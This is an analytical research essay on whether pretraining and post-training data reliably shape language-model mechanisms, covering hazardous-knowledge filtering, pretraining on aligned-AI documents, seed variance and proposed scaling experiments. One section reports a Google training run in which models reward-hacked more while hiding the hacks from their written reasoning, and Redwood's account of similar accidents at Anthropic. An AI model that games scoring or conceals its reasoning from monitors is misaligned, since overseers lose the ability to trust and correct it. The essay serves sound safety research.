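If fine-tuning is only a wrapper around what a model learned in pretraining, a difference made during pretraining should outlast one made afterwards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, either with or without documents on the hazardous topics. Their strictest filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in the final stage, including many harmless ones. They replaced the removed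 text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

The filtered models had about as much general knowledge as the unfiltered model. On questions about the removed topics, they did no better than chance when they rated each answer without seeing the alternatives.

The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed topics. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models were still substantially resistant to relearning the material. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had usually failed within several hundred steps.

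Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the hazardous knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics.

This is good evidence that a pretraining difference can last, but missing facts are especially likely to stay missing. A model can't learn a fact from later training if the text doesn't contain or imply it, whereas a general mechanism such as copying could form again from almost any text with repetition. A developer who suppressed induction heads during pretraining should expect them to return more easily than the missing biology knowledge.

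The filtered models also answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so filtering had removed facts but not the ability to find and use information in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues skipped instruction tuning as well. They tested whether the difference survives deliberate attacks and harmless fine-tuning, but not whether it survives the full process that produces an assistant.

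They had less success adding data. They rewrote the hazardous papers to contain false information and mixed them into the final stage of pretraining, hoping to make the knowledge even harder to restore. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous topics. The false papers may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit weaknesses in the test. For example, always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original four-option questions.

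### What pretraining text says about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked in *Alignment Pretraining* whether a model's behaviour depends on how its training text describes AI systems. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. One model had ordinary text, and another had text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two had ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

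They tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. For example, an AI system designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The team wrote synthetic documents about 2,671 of the scenarios and held out the rest to test whether the effect would generalise. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

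| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Scenarios kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, based on Olmo 3's. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations (about 4 billion tokens over two passes) and preference tuning on 270,000 pairs of answers. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time in the covered scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained with extra documents on aligned AI. Much of the difference made in pretraining therefore remained.

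Before post-training, the model trained on the documents about misaligned AI behaved worst of the four on the covered scenarios, but afterwards it behaved better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour early in training make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. A developer who tested only the pretrained models would have ranked these two datasets in the wrong order.

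The documents also worked when they were added after pretraining. The team took a model that had finished pretraining and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them from documents about aligned AI. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such documents throughout. The late version needed less than a tenth as many synthetic tokens, which fits the earlier observation that late data influence behaviour more than early data. A developer could therefore test such data without repeating the whole pretraining run.

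Each condition had only one training run, so the error bars cover differences between eight wordings of the prompt, not between seeds. A gap of 25 percentage points is probably too large to be chance, but the reversal for the documents about misaligned AI is less certain.

The post-training was also light by frontier standards. Supervised fine-tuning used less than 1% as many tokens as pretraining, and there was no reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Ji and colleagues that language models tend to revert to pretrained behaviour when trained further, and that this tendency grows with model size and more pretraining data. If so, pretraining differences might persist more strongly in frontier models, but frontier post-training is much more extensive.

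Both experiments measured what the models knew or chose, not the mechanisms behind their answers. The model trained on documents about aligned AI might follow a general rule about how AI assistants should act, or it might recognise the kind of option that the documents favoured. These mechanisms would give the same answers on most of the test but could lead to different behaviour in a long task with no such options.

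Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may make it misbehave much more broadly. The extra documents on aligned AI did not prevent this, which is mild evidence against a robust general rule.

Both teams have released their models, so other researchers could look for the mechanisms and compare them. The models in each set are unusually suitable for this because they have the same architecture and differ mainly in their training data.

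### The variation that post-training adds

Even if a pretraining difference survives post-training, post-training has random choices of its own. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 21 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. The accuracy scores hardly improved, so they spent several weeks building five more training datasets, none of which helped. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the small matrices that fine-tuning added to the model.

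| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The gap of 7.7 points between the best and worst seeds was larger than any effect of data or training recipe that they had measured. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated how many seeds they would have needed to detect those effects reliably. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation σ, and the true difference between two recipes is Δ, the number of seeds for each recipe is about

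n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)²

With σ = 4.4, a 90% chance of detecting the largest reported effect, 6.3 points, at the 5% significance level would have required 11 seeds per recipe. An effect of 3.2 points would have required 40. Three runs give only a rough estimate of σ, especially when one of them causes most of the spread, but the usual practice of one run per recipe is clearly inadequate here.

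The seeds did agree on the behaviour that the training targeted. Before fine-tuning, none of 1,000 reasoning samples was in Greek, even when the question was in Greek. After fine-tuning, the released models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time, and models from all three seeds reasoned in Greek on Greek questions. Training can therefore produce one property reliably while another varies with the seed.

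A large change in score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model reasons differently. In one case, changing the seed reduced the share of true statements that a model labelled as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, without affecting the other two categories. Kirouane and Petrocheilos think the model's default answer shifted from "true" to "unknown" while its logical ability stayed the same. The worst run in the table also omitted the requested final line from 41% of its answers, so formatting could account for part of its low score.

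Further training with reinforcement learning reduced some of these problems. It rewarded answers that an automatic checker accepted, and the share of answers without the requested format fell from 24% to 2.5%, an improvement not seen in a control run with random rewards. The model still reasoned in Greek 98.2% of the time, although the rewards depended only on accuracy. This is a modest example of an earlier training effect persisting through reinforcement learning that didn't reward it.

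Reinforcement learning could also increase differences between runs, because a model learns from its own attempts. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. Similarly, if a model has two equally rewarded ways of answering and uses one slightly more often at first, it could get more practice at that one. Real training methods weaken this effect by comparing each attempt with the average reward, and many also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point.

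An OpenAI employee who posts on X as roon says that a new reinforcement-learning seed gives a model a slightly different personality even when the dataset stays the same. OpenAI tries to limit these differences because users become attached to particular models, but roon calls this a very hard problem.

This testimony is useful because few people outside a frontier laboratory can compare repeated runs of such models, and companies have little reason to advertise that they can't reproduce a product's personality. But roon gave no measurements and did not define personality, so we can't tell how large the differences are. They might be mostly differences in tone, which could come from a small change in the probabilities of a few words. The statement is reasonable evidence that frontier post-training doesn't make every run alike, but only weak evidence that the runs use different mechanisms.

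### An accidental penalty at Google

Post-training can change a model in unintended ways. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes one example, a reinforcement-learning run in which a penalty for reward hacking also accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem.

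*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, the use of hacking-related terms fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model began with 1,000 hacks in a fixed number of tasks, and that the number of hacks rose by the same 26%. At the start, 112 would have been silent and 888 open. By the end, 459 of the 1,260 hacks would have been silent and 801 open. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones fell by only about 10%. The terms could still have become 61% rarer if the model discussed each open hack more briefly.

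In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model's discussion of hacks stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the decline. Google used a small run that was not part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

The incident was an unplanned intervention that changed the model's written reasoning more than its behaviour. Similarly, when Şahin and colleagues penalised the attention pattern typical of induction heads, the models learned to copy in another way. In both cases, training penalised a sign of the behaviour but still rewarded the behaviour itself. A developer who judged the penalty by the model's written reasoning would have thought it was working.

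The measurements do not show what changed inside the model. It may have kept using the same shortcuts but stopped writing about them, or it may have switched to shortcuts that needed less planning. Telling these apart would require comparing the model's internal activity before and after the run.

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes several similar accidents at Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning). It warns that if Anthropic uses reasoning from the affected models to start training later ones, the later models could partly inherit the tendency to conceal their reasoning. Successive models from the same developer would then not be independent training runs, and if they share a mechanism, they may have inherited it instead of converging on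 it.

### What a single undisclosed run hides

Frontier developers often disclose few details about their training data. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a model card from 2025, lists web documents, code, images, audio and video as pretraining data. It lists instructions, human preferences and examples of tool use as post-training data, without giving their proportions. The later report on Gemini 4 Argon has about one page on model training and about thirty on the risk of losing control of the model.

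O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers mentioned filtering harmful material from their pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

Without these details, outsiders can't connect a mechanism to the data that produced it. If two versions of a model behave differently, the cause might be new pretraining data or a different reward, seed or architecture. Even with a full list of the data, outsiders couldn't separate these causes, because developers usually change several at once.

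Researchers with access to a finished model's weights can still study its mechanisms, but a single model is almost no guide to how often a mechanism forms. Suppose a mechanism appears in a fraction p of runs. The chance of finding it in all of k independent runs is pᵏ, so the lowest value of p that a 95% confidence bound allows is

p = 0.05^(1/k)

If researchers find a mechanism in one frontier model, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the share of training runs that form it is 5%. The mechanism might be almost universal, or it might form in only one run in twenty. If ten independent runs all had it, the bound would rise to 74%.

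A developer may also train several versions of a model with different reinforcement-learning seeds and release only the one with the best scores or the most appealing personality. Outsiders wouldn't know how many other versions there were or how they behaved. Comparing models from different companies doesn't solve this problem, because each company may have selected its model in the same way, and the models probably learned from much of the same web text.

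Developers know more than outsiders. They usually have only one full pretraining run of each model, but they can examine it while it is in progress. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that a model's intermediate checkpoints predict what the finished model will have memorised better than smaller, fully trained models do. If this is also true of mechanisms, the most useful evidence about a frontier run is in its intermediate checkpoints, which outsiders rarely see.

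## Experiments that could settle whether mechanisms can be controlled at scale

No study so far has repeated training enough times to show how often a mechanism forms while also using a model large enough to stand in for a frontier run. Doing both in one experiment would cost too much, but three linked experiments could come close: training models at a range of sizes, branching new runs from a large one, and post-training those branches. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes a similar process for use during training, in which a developer monitors some quantity, intervenes when it leaves a preset range, and checks that the effect lasts. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, but no published system carries out all of them at scale.

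### Two mechanisms and two interventions

Copying by induction heads is a hard test of control because it greatly helps models predict ordinary text. Trott expects these heads to recur across models because what they do is so close to the training objective, next-token prediction. The two bracket rules are a hard test of convergence because both fit the training strings equally well.

The copying experiment would use Şahin and colleagues' masking at four levels, leaving 0%, 50%, 80% or 95% of repeated token pairs out of the loss. Suppose induction heads form after a fixed amount of practice at copying, which takes 2.5 billion tokens without masking. Masking 50%, 80% or 95% of the pairs should then delay the heads to 5, 12.5 or 50 billion tokens. At 95% masking, a model trained on 20 billion tokens would have no induction heads, but one trained on 200 billion would. If masking instead teaches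 the model that copying is usually wrong, the heads should be missing from the longer run too.

For the bracket rules, 1% of the training text would be labelled strings of two invented symbols. Real brackets would be unsuitable because the model could learn the Nested rule from program code, which nearly always nests them correctly. Every string would satisfy both rules or neither. The dose is the share of invalid strings that are almost nested, meaning correct apart from two extra closing symbols. It would start at their natural share of about 0.5% and rise to 2%, 9% and 37%. All of Wang and Murfet's toy networks learned Equal-Count at roughly the highest of these doses.

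The bracket rules have no practical importance, but researchers can write both of them down before training.

### Identifying the mechanism in each run

Each finished model would go through a removal test, a transfer test and an out-of-distribution test.

In the removal test, researchers switch off all the induction heads together, or all the heads that track brackets, and compare the damage with the effect of switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads. They should measure the damage by running the altered model rather than use the popular shortcut of estimating it from gradients. When McCann tried the shortcut on a fully trained Pythia-70M, the estimates had a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects. A slower method, which adds up gradients along a path from a component's average activity to its actual activity, reached 0.98.

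The transfer test checks whether two models share a mechanism. Researchers align the models' coordinates with a rotation, then insert the activity of one model's heads (the donor) into the other (the recipient). If the models share the mechanism, the recipient should now reject strings that it would normally accept but the donor rejects. Even models from the same run need aligning. When McCann applied a dictionary of features from an early Pythia checkpoint to the final one, it failed without a rotation but explained 73% of the variation with one. Since a rotation can also score well on structured noise, the test should measure the recipient's answers rather than how well its activity can be reconstructed.

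The out-of-distribution test for copying uses repeated random sequences that are longer than any repeated passage in training. The test for brackets uses 1,000 strings like `))((`, which the Nested rule rejects and the Equal-Count rule accepts. A model that rejects at least 90% of them counts as Nested, one that rejects at most 10% counts as Equal-Count, and the rest count as neither.

Some control runs should change the same amount of data at random, by masking random tokens or repeating random invalid strings. Researchers should also test abilities that the intervention isn't meant to affect. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which deleting some personal information from the training data made a model memorise more of the personal information that remained.

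The table shows how to read the results at any one model size.

| Favours | Copying | Bracket rules |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Induction heads form at every dose, if sometimes late, and copying depends on them | Nearly all runs learn the same rule at every dose |
| Control | Heads form in nearly all runs without masking and in almost none at a high dose, even in long runs | Nearly all runs learn one rule at a low dose and the other at a high dose |
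| Partial control | Heads form in fewer runs as the dose rises, but some runs still have them | The share of runs that learn each rule changes with the dose, but runs stay split |
| Neither | Heads form in some runs and not in others, regardless of dose | Runs split in the same proportions at every dose |

A developer could use control over copying only if it worked at a dose that left the loss close to normal, so researchers should report the loss at every dose. The result may also change with model size. If small models showed control but larger ones converged to the same mechanism, experiments on small models alone would have misled the developer, and testing intermediate sizes would show where the change happened.

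### A ladder of model sizes

Suppose a mechanism forms in 30% of runs on one dataset, and researchers want to detect a rise to 70% on another. For an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of runs per dataset is

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and p̄ is their average. Here that gives (1.386 + 0.544)² / 0.4² ≈ 23.3, or 24 runs per dataset. A standard correction for small samples raises it to 29. Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% would take about 93.

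Strict control is easier to detect. Suppose four runs on one dataset all learn Nested and four on another all learn Equal-Count. There are 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four, and only two separate the rules perfectly, so chance would produce this result about 3% of the time. But at 95% confidence, four successes out of four show only that a mechanism forms in at least 47% of runs. With 24 out of 24, the bound rises to 88%.

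Finding no difference would not rule out an effect of the data. If 12 of 24 runs learned Nested on each dataset, the 95% interval for the difference in share would still extend 28 percentage points in either direction.

Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. One run of a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, and 48 runs take 5.8 × 10²¹, about the same as training one 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens. The research organisation Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is enough to run the 48-run comparison about 87,000 times. Epoch AI also estimates that the training computation of frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, so the newest runs are probably larger.

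These runs test extrapolation only if the researchers publish a prediction for each model size before training that model. Biderman and colleagues describe a case in which researchers predicted that models would be more likely to memorise text seen late in training. The first experiments showed no effect of order, but later ones with better methods confirmed the prediction. Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning of new behaviour is retrospective. Researchers also need to set thresholds in advance. McCann set a limit on how far a trained network could differ from his description of its algorithm. The difference was 1.74 times the limit, and he reported a near miss instead of raising the limit.

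A simple way to make the prediction is to assume that the log odds of learning a rule, ln(p/(1 − p)), change by the same amount each time the model becomes four times larger. Suppose that at the highest dose, 90% of models with 62.5 million parameters learn Equal-Count, and 80% of models with 250 million do. The log odds fall from 2.20 to 1.39, so the predicted log odds at 1 billion parameters are 0.58, which means 64% of models would learn the rule. With 24 runs at each of the smaller sizes, the 95% interval would run from 14% to 95%, and almost any result would be consistent with the prediction. With 200 runs at each, it would run from 44% to 80%. Most of the runs should therefore be at the smaller sizes, where each run takes less compute.

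| Parameters | Doses | Runs per dose | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5 million | 4 | 200 | 6.0 × 10²¹ |
| 250 million | 4 | 200 | 2.4 × 10²² |
| 1 billion | 2 | 24 | 5.8 × 10²¹ |
| 4 billion | 2 | 4 | 3.8 × 10²¹ |
| 16 billion | 2 | 1 | 3.8 × 10²¹ |

Every model in this bracket experiment trains on 20 billion tokens, so only size changes from row to row. Training length needs a separate test, because a longer run can favour a different solution. Training another 48 models with 250 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each would provide that test and add 1.4 × 10²² operations. The copying experiment would need only about five runs per dose at the three smaller sizes, because masking has a large effect. The ladder, including both experiments and the random controls, would take about 7.5 × 10²² operations, or 7% of the operations used to pretrain the largest Olmo 3 model.

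Each step multiplies the computation by four. The best forecasting method of this kind that Barez and colleagues describe, from 2024, covers one such step. It used small models to predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Predicting two or three steps ahead would be more ambitious and more useful to a frontier developer.

### What one run per dataset can show

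The largest models in the ladder have only one run on each dataset. That can be enough if the measure is continuous and researchers know from smaller models how much it varies between seeds. If the standard deviation between seeds is σ, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2·σ. A gap is then significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 × √2·σ ≈ 2.8σ, and a true difference of about 4σ has an 80% chance of producing such a gap.

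For example, if copying accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, any gap above 14 points is significant. Şahin and colleagues found a gap of 80 points after 5,000 steps, so a similar effect would stand out even if the variation were several times larger at the new size. Researchers should allow for larger variation, because the outliers that van der Wal and colleagues found appeared only at their largest model size.

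This reasoning fails for the bracket rules if runs cluster around one rule or the other, because a single run shows only which cluster it landed in. One run on each dataset can still help to choose between predictions. Suppose the control hypothesis predicts that 95% of runs on one dataset learn Nested and 95% on the other learn Equal-Count. The pair would match this pattern with probability 0.95² ≈ 0.90. If runs instead converged, with 95% learning Nested on both datasets, the probability of a match would be 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05, so a match would favour control over convergence by 19 to 1. If every run were equally likely to learn either rule, the probability of a match would be 0.25, and a match would favour control by less than 4 to 1.

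Researchers could also get more observations from each run. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments at once in models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. The experiments together changed 1.8% of the 210 billion training tokens and reproduced findings from five earlier studies, with minimal effect on the model's overall performance. A 16-billion-parameter run could similarly contain 48 versions of the bracket task, each with its own pair of symbols, with 24 chosen at random to receive the high dose.

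The risk is that the model would learn one rule and apply it to all 48 versions. Bordt and Pawelczyk continued training an existing model to test for interactions between experiments, and found that the interactions were negligible. But their experiments, which included planting fictional facts and adding watermarks, were much less alike than 48 bracket tasks would be.

### Branches from one large run

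No model in the ladder trains for nearly as long as a frontier model. Experimenters can reach that scale by branching, which means copying a checkpoint of a large run and continuing to train it on two different data mixtures. The copy has to include the optimiser's state (the running averages it uses to set each step) as well as the weights, and both branches should keep the original learning-rate schedule. Continuing the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for 100 billion tokens would take 1.9 × 10²² operations per branch, less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain it.

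In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used this method to study facts. They took early checkpoints of OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and found facts the models were about to learn, such as the capital of France. They replaced the documents that mentioned both "France" and "Paris", then repeated 500 steps of training for the smaller model and 150 for the larger. Accuracy on the targeted facts fell, while accuracy on other facts hardly changed. But the models still scored 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always guesses the most common answer, so those documents were only part of the reason the models learned the facts.

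They also found that repeating the same training from the same checkpoint, on the same data in the same order, gave different results, probably because of how the work was spread across processors. They therefore ran each condition three to five times. A branching experiment on mechanisms needs exact repeats like these, a branch that sees the original data in a new order, and a branch with a random change of the same size. The comparison branch should continue on the old mixture for the same number of tokens, as in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025).

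Branches share everything that happened before the split, which may include the choice of mechanism. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) measured how soon training settles on one outcome in image classifiers. The researchers copied a partly trained network, trained the two copies on the same images in different orders, and tested networks made by mixing the two copies' weights. If no mixture makes noticeably more errors than the copies, both copies are in the same region of weight space. This happened when the split came after 3% of training for a small network and after 20% for ResNet-50, a larger network trained on ImageNet. When the split came at the start, some mixtures of the larger networks did no better than guessing.

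*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) later reproduced this pattern in a deeper network. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also found that branches from different early runs ended up in different regions, even when they split at the same point and then trained on the same data in the same order.

Ten branches from one checkpoint may therefore be closer to one seed than to ten, so their agreement would be weak evidence of convergence. A new data mixture that changes the mechanism would be good evidence of control from the split onwards, but a mixture that fails to change it after the split might still have worked from the start of training. The networks tested were image classifiers, however, and their branches differed only in data order and random alterations to the images, so changing the content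 of the data might move a language model further.

Researchers could measure how much branching misses by using 1-billion-parameter models, which they can also train from the start. They would train six models with different seeds and split each one after 1%, 15% and 50% of training. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that language models memorise new text most readily when they are 10% to 20% of the way through training, so the middle split might be especially sensitive. The probability that all six pairs of branches would differ in mechanism in the same direction by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 3%. An intervention that worked after 1% of training but not after 50% would show roughly when the choice of mechanism became fixed.

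Experiments can also vary only the early data. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) did this with a model of about 350 million parameters. Two runs started from the same weights and used the same 3 billion tokens, but one began with a specially ordered curriculum. Later stages of training branched from the saved states of each run.

### The same post-training for both branches

Both branches would then go through the same supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The prompts, scoring and number of updates in reinforcement learning can be the same for both, but the training can't be identical because each model learns from its own answers. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) shows that the basic procedure is practical. Its five branches came from one pretrained checkpoint, and one branch differed only in data order. Its evaluation after post-training covered coding, mathematics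 and four other areas. Researchers studying mechanisms would have to add the removal, transfer and out-of-distribution tests.

They should run these tests after each stage so that, if a difference disappears, they can tell which stage removed it. Each branch also needs several post-training seeds, because Kirouane and Petrocheilos found large differences between seeds. These repeats would measure the variation that post-training adds but would not count as extra pretraining runs.

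Ordinary post-training data contain none of the invented symbols, so a model could lose its bracket rule through disuse. Adding a few strings that both rules classify alike would keep the model's rule in use without favouring either one. For copying, suppressed induction heads may instead return during post-training, and researchers should record how many tokens that takes.

If the branches still use different mechanisms at the end, the developer's choice of pretraining data has affected the finished model. If they share one, post-training has overridden that choice, and a developer who wants to control the mechanism should try to do so during post-training. The branches might also behave alike while still using different mechanisms. Briefly fine-tuning both on the original strings would then show whether the old difference in behaviour returns.

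### Who could run these experiments

A university group could run much of the ladder. If one processor sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is realistic for current chips, the 48 runs at 1 billion parameters would take about 4,000 processor-hours, or less than three days on 64 processors. The whole ladder would take about ten days on 224 processors, the number the Olmo team used for its extra reinforcement learning.

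Branching a 32-billion-parameter model requires a larger budget and a very open developer, such as the Allen Institute for AI. Outsiders would need checkpoints from throughout the run, including the optimiser's state, and the exact training batches in order. Van der Wal and colleagues released the shuffled data for each of their seeds, which makes this kind of experiment possible for small Pythia models. For post-training, outsiders would also need the prompts, the scoring code and the number of versions the developer trained and discarded.

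Only frontier developers can branch a frontier run. A branch lasting 1% of a run the size of Grok 4's would take 5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly five times as many as pretraining the largest Olmo 3 model took. That is large for an experiment, but these companies already run experiments on a huge scale. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre at the end of 2025 could complete more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected 2025 spending on computing for research and development at about $9 billion.

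A frontier developer could take part without releasing its weights or data. Outside researchers would publish their predictions and supply the bracket strings, and the developer would add the strings to a planned run. The developer would then run the agreed tests on several checkpoints and on the post-trained model. It would publish the results for every branch and seed, including any it never released.

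## How much research priority the question deserves

The researchers who could run these experiments could also work on safety measures for models already in use. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, part of a 2025 survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time people study how structure forms in models as they train. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 work on nudging models towards better outputs, including the post-training teams at most laboratories. Moving 20 people from the second group to the first would enlarge the first by at least 40% and shrink the second by less than 4%, so in practice the dispute is about whether a small field should grow.

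### The case for high priority

Biderman and colleagues argue that developers rely too heavily on fixing models after training. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model kept its bias.

Biderman and colleagues want a science of training that would let developers predict a property of a model before its run finishes, redirect a run that is going wrong and, hardest of all, design a run that reliably produces a chosen property. Prediction requires convergence across seeds, or at least knowing what share of seeds produce the property, while design requires control over the result. For example, a developer might want an image generator to show women in each profession in the same proportion as in US labour statistics. Biderman and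 colleagues point out that matching those proportions in the training images doesn't achieve this, and that no current training method does.

Timaeus, a non-profit research group, makes a case more specific to safety. *SLT for AI Safety* (2025) argues that developers align models with essentially the same methods they use to make them more capable, and that the main difference is the choice of data. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) adds that data shape the mechanisms inside a model, and that these mechanisms determine how it behaves in new situations. Two models that do equally well in tests could therefore behave differently after release, as the bracket networks did on unfamiliar strings.

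They also warn that even data that completely specify the right behaviour may fail to produce it, because the network can learn a simpler shortcut if there are too few examples. The log-odds formula from singular learning theory indicates how many errors a shortcut can make and still be favoured. Olmo 3's preference tuning used 200,000 pairs of answers. If a shortcut is simpler than the intended behaviour by 10 units of λ, its simplicity offsets 10 × ln(200,000) ≈ 122 nats of extra loss. The formula would therefore favour it even if it did one nat worse on 121 of the pairs, or about one in 1,650. In a pretraining run of 10 trillion tokens, the formula would favour the same shortcut only if it made such an error on no more than about one token in 33 billion. Rare exceptions to a rule might therefore be much harder to teach in post-training. But post-training starts from a network that has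 already learned a great deal, so the formula is only a rough guide there.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite steam engines to show why theory matters. Engineers first improved the engines by tinkering, but accidents at higher pressures led to government investigations, and safe operation came to depend on thermodynamics. Hoogland (2025) draws the same parallel in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. The history suggests that theory eventually becomes necessary, though in this account the accidents came before the theory. Biderman and colleagues give an example closer to the experiments proposed here. The Wright brothers made progress by systematically measuring lift and drag in a wind tunnel, before a full theory existed.

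The research has started to produce results at a useful scale. In early 2025, Timaeus had eight staff and about $2.5 million for the year. It had applied its measurements to models with billions of parameters, but acknowledged that it had not shown they would work on frontier models or improve safety (Timaeus, 2025). In September 2026, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reported the first practical use of patterning, the method behind the bracket experiment.

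They used it on a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Reward models score answers during post-training and tend to favour long, heavily formatted ones. The data already contains this bias, as the preferred answer is the longer one in 56% to 63% of comparisons in open datasets. The team reweighted the training pairs and retrained the model with five seeds. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where the right answer did, so the model was relying much less on style. The same weights also reduced the bias in models with 2 and 27 billion parameters.

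However, the team measured accuracy and did not identify the mechanism. A rival method that adjusts a finished reward model without retraining it gained up to 13.2 points on the harder pairs, compared with 14.2 here, though on a different model. A developer who only wanted less biased scores might not need to change the data.

### Four objections and the replies to them

Biderman and colleagues describe an opposing view, "engineering sufficiency", which holds that large experiments, benchmarks and later fixes are enough as long as systems keep improving. They reply that this approach can't anticipate failures, and that success at one scale is a limited guide to the next. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that studying mechanisms would do better. Developers already use small runs to help choose training data without knowing which mechanisms the data produce.

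Other critics doubt that a theory of neural networks is possible, because the networks are so complex and their training so random. Biderman and colleagues answer that scaling laws already predict loss, and that genetics and thermodynamics use statistics to describe random processes. This is a good answer to those critics, but predicting average loss is much easier than predicting a mechanism. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* also predicts that theory will mainly describe coarse statistics and will break down in many small, handcrafted cases. Those could include the toy tasks that provide the clearest evidence about mechanisms. A more realistic aim would be to follow geneticists, who can predict what share of offspring will inherit a trait without predicting which ones. Seed sweeps might similarly show what share of training runs will learn a given mechanism.

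Some researchers would hand the work over to AI systems and accept whatever reliably produces better models, whether or not people understand why. Biderman and colleagues object that this confuses optimisation with understanding and would leave developers with models whose failures they can't explain. This is their least convincing reply, because an AI system could run seed sweeps and publish a prediction for the next model size, and a correct prediction would be equally good evidence whether a person or an AI system made it.

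Safety pragmatists prefer post-training measures that reduce harm now, because developers won't wait for a deeper understanding before releasing models. Biderman and colleagues agree that such measures are often necessary, but they blame the habit of fixing models after training for recurring problems such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. They cite O'Brien's team, whose filtering of hazardous documents held up better than earlier safeguards. That is good evidence for acting early in training but weaker evidence for studying mechanisms, because the team could filter the documents without knowing how the model would have used them.

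### The pragmatic turn in interpretability

Some of the strongest arguments for other priorities come from interpretability researchers. Neel Nanda, who worked out how a small network does modular addition, now leads a team at Google DeepMind that has given up on reverse-engineering whole networks. In his introduction to a 2025 interview with Nanda, Wiblin called the most ambitious version of that project "probably dead". In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues for testing methods on specific problems in today's models instead.

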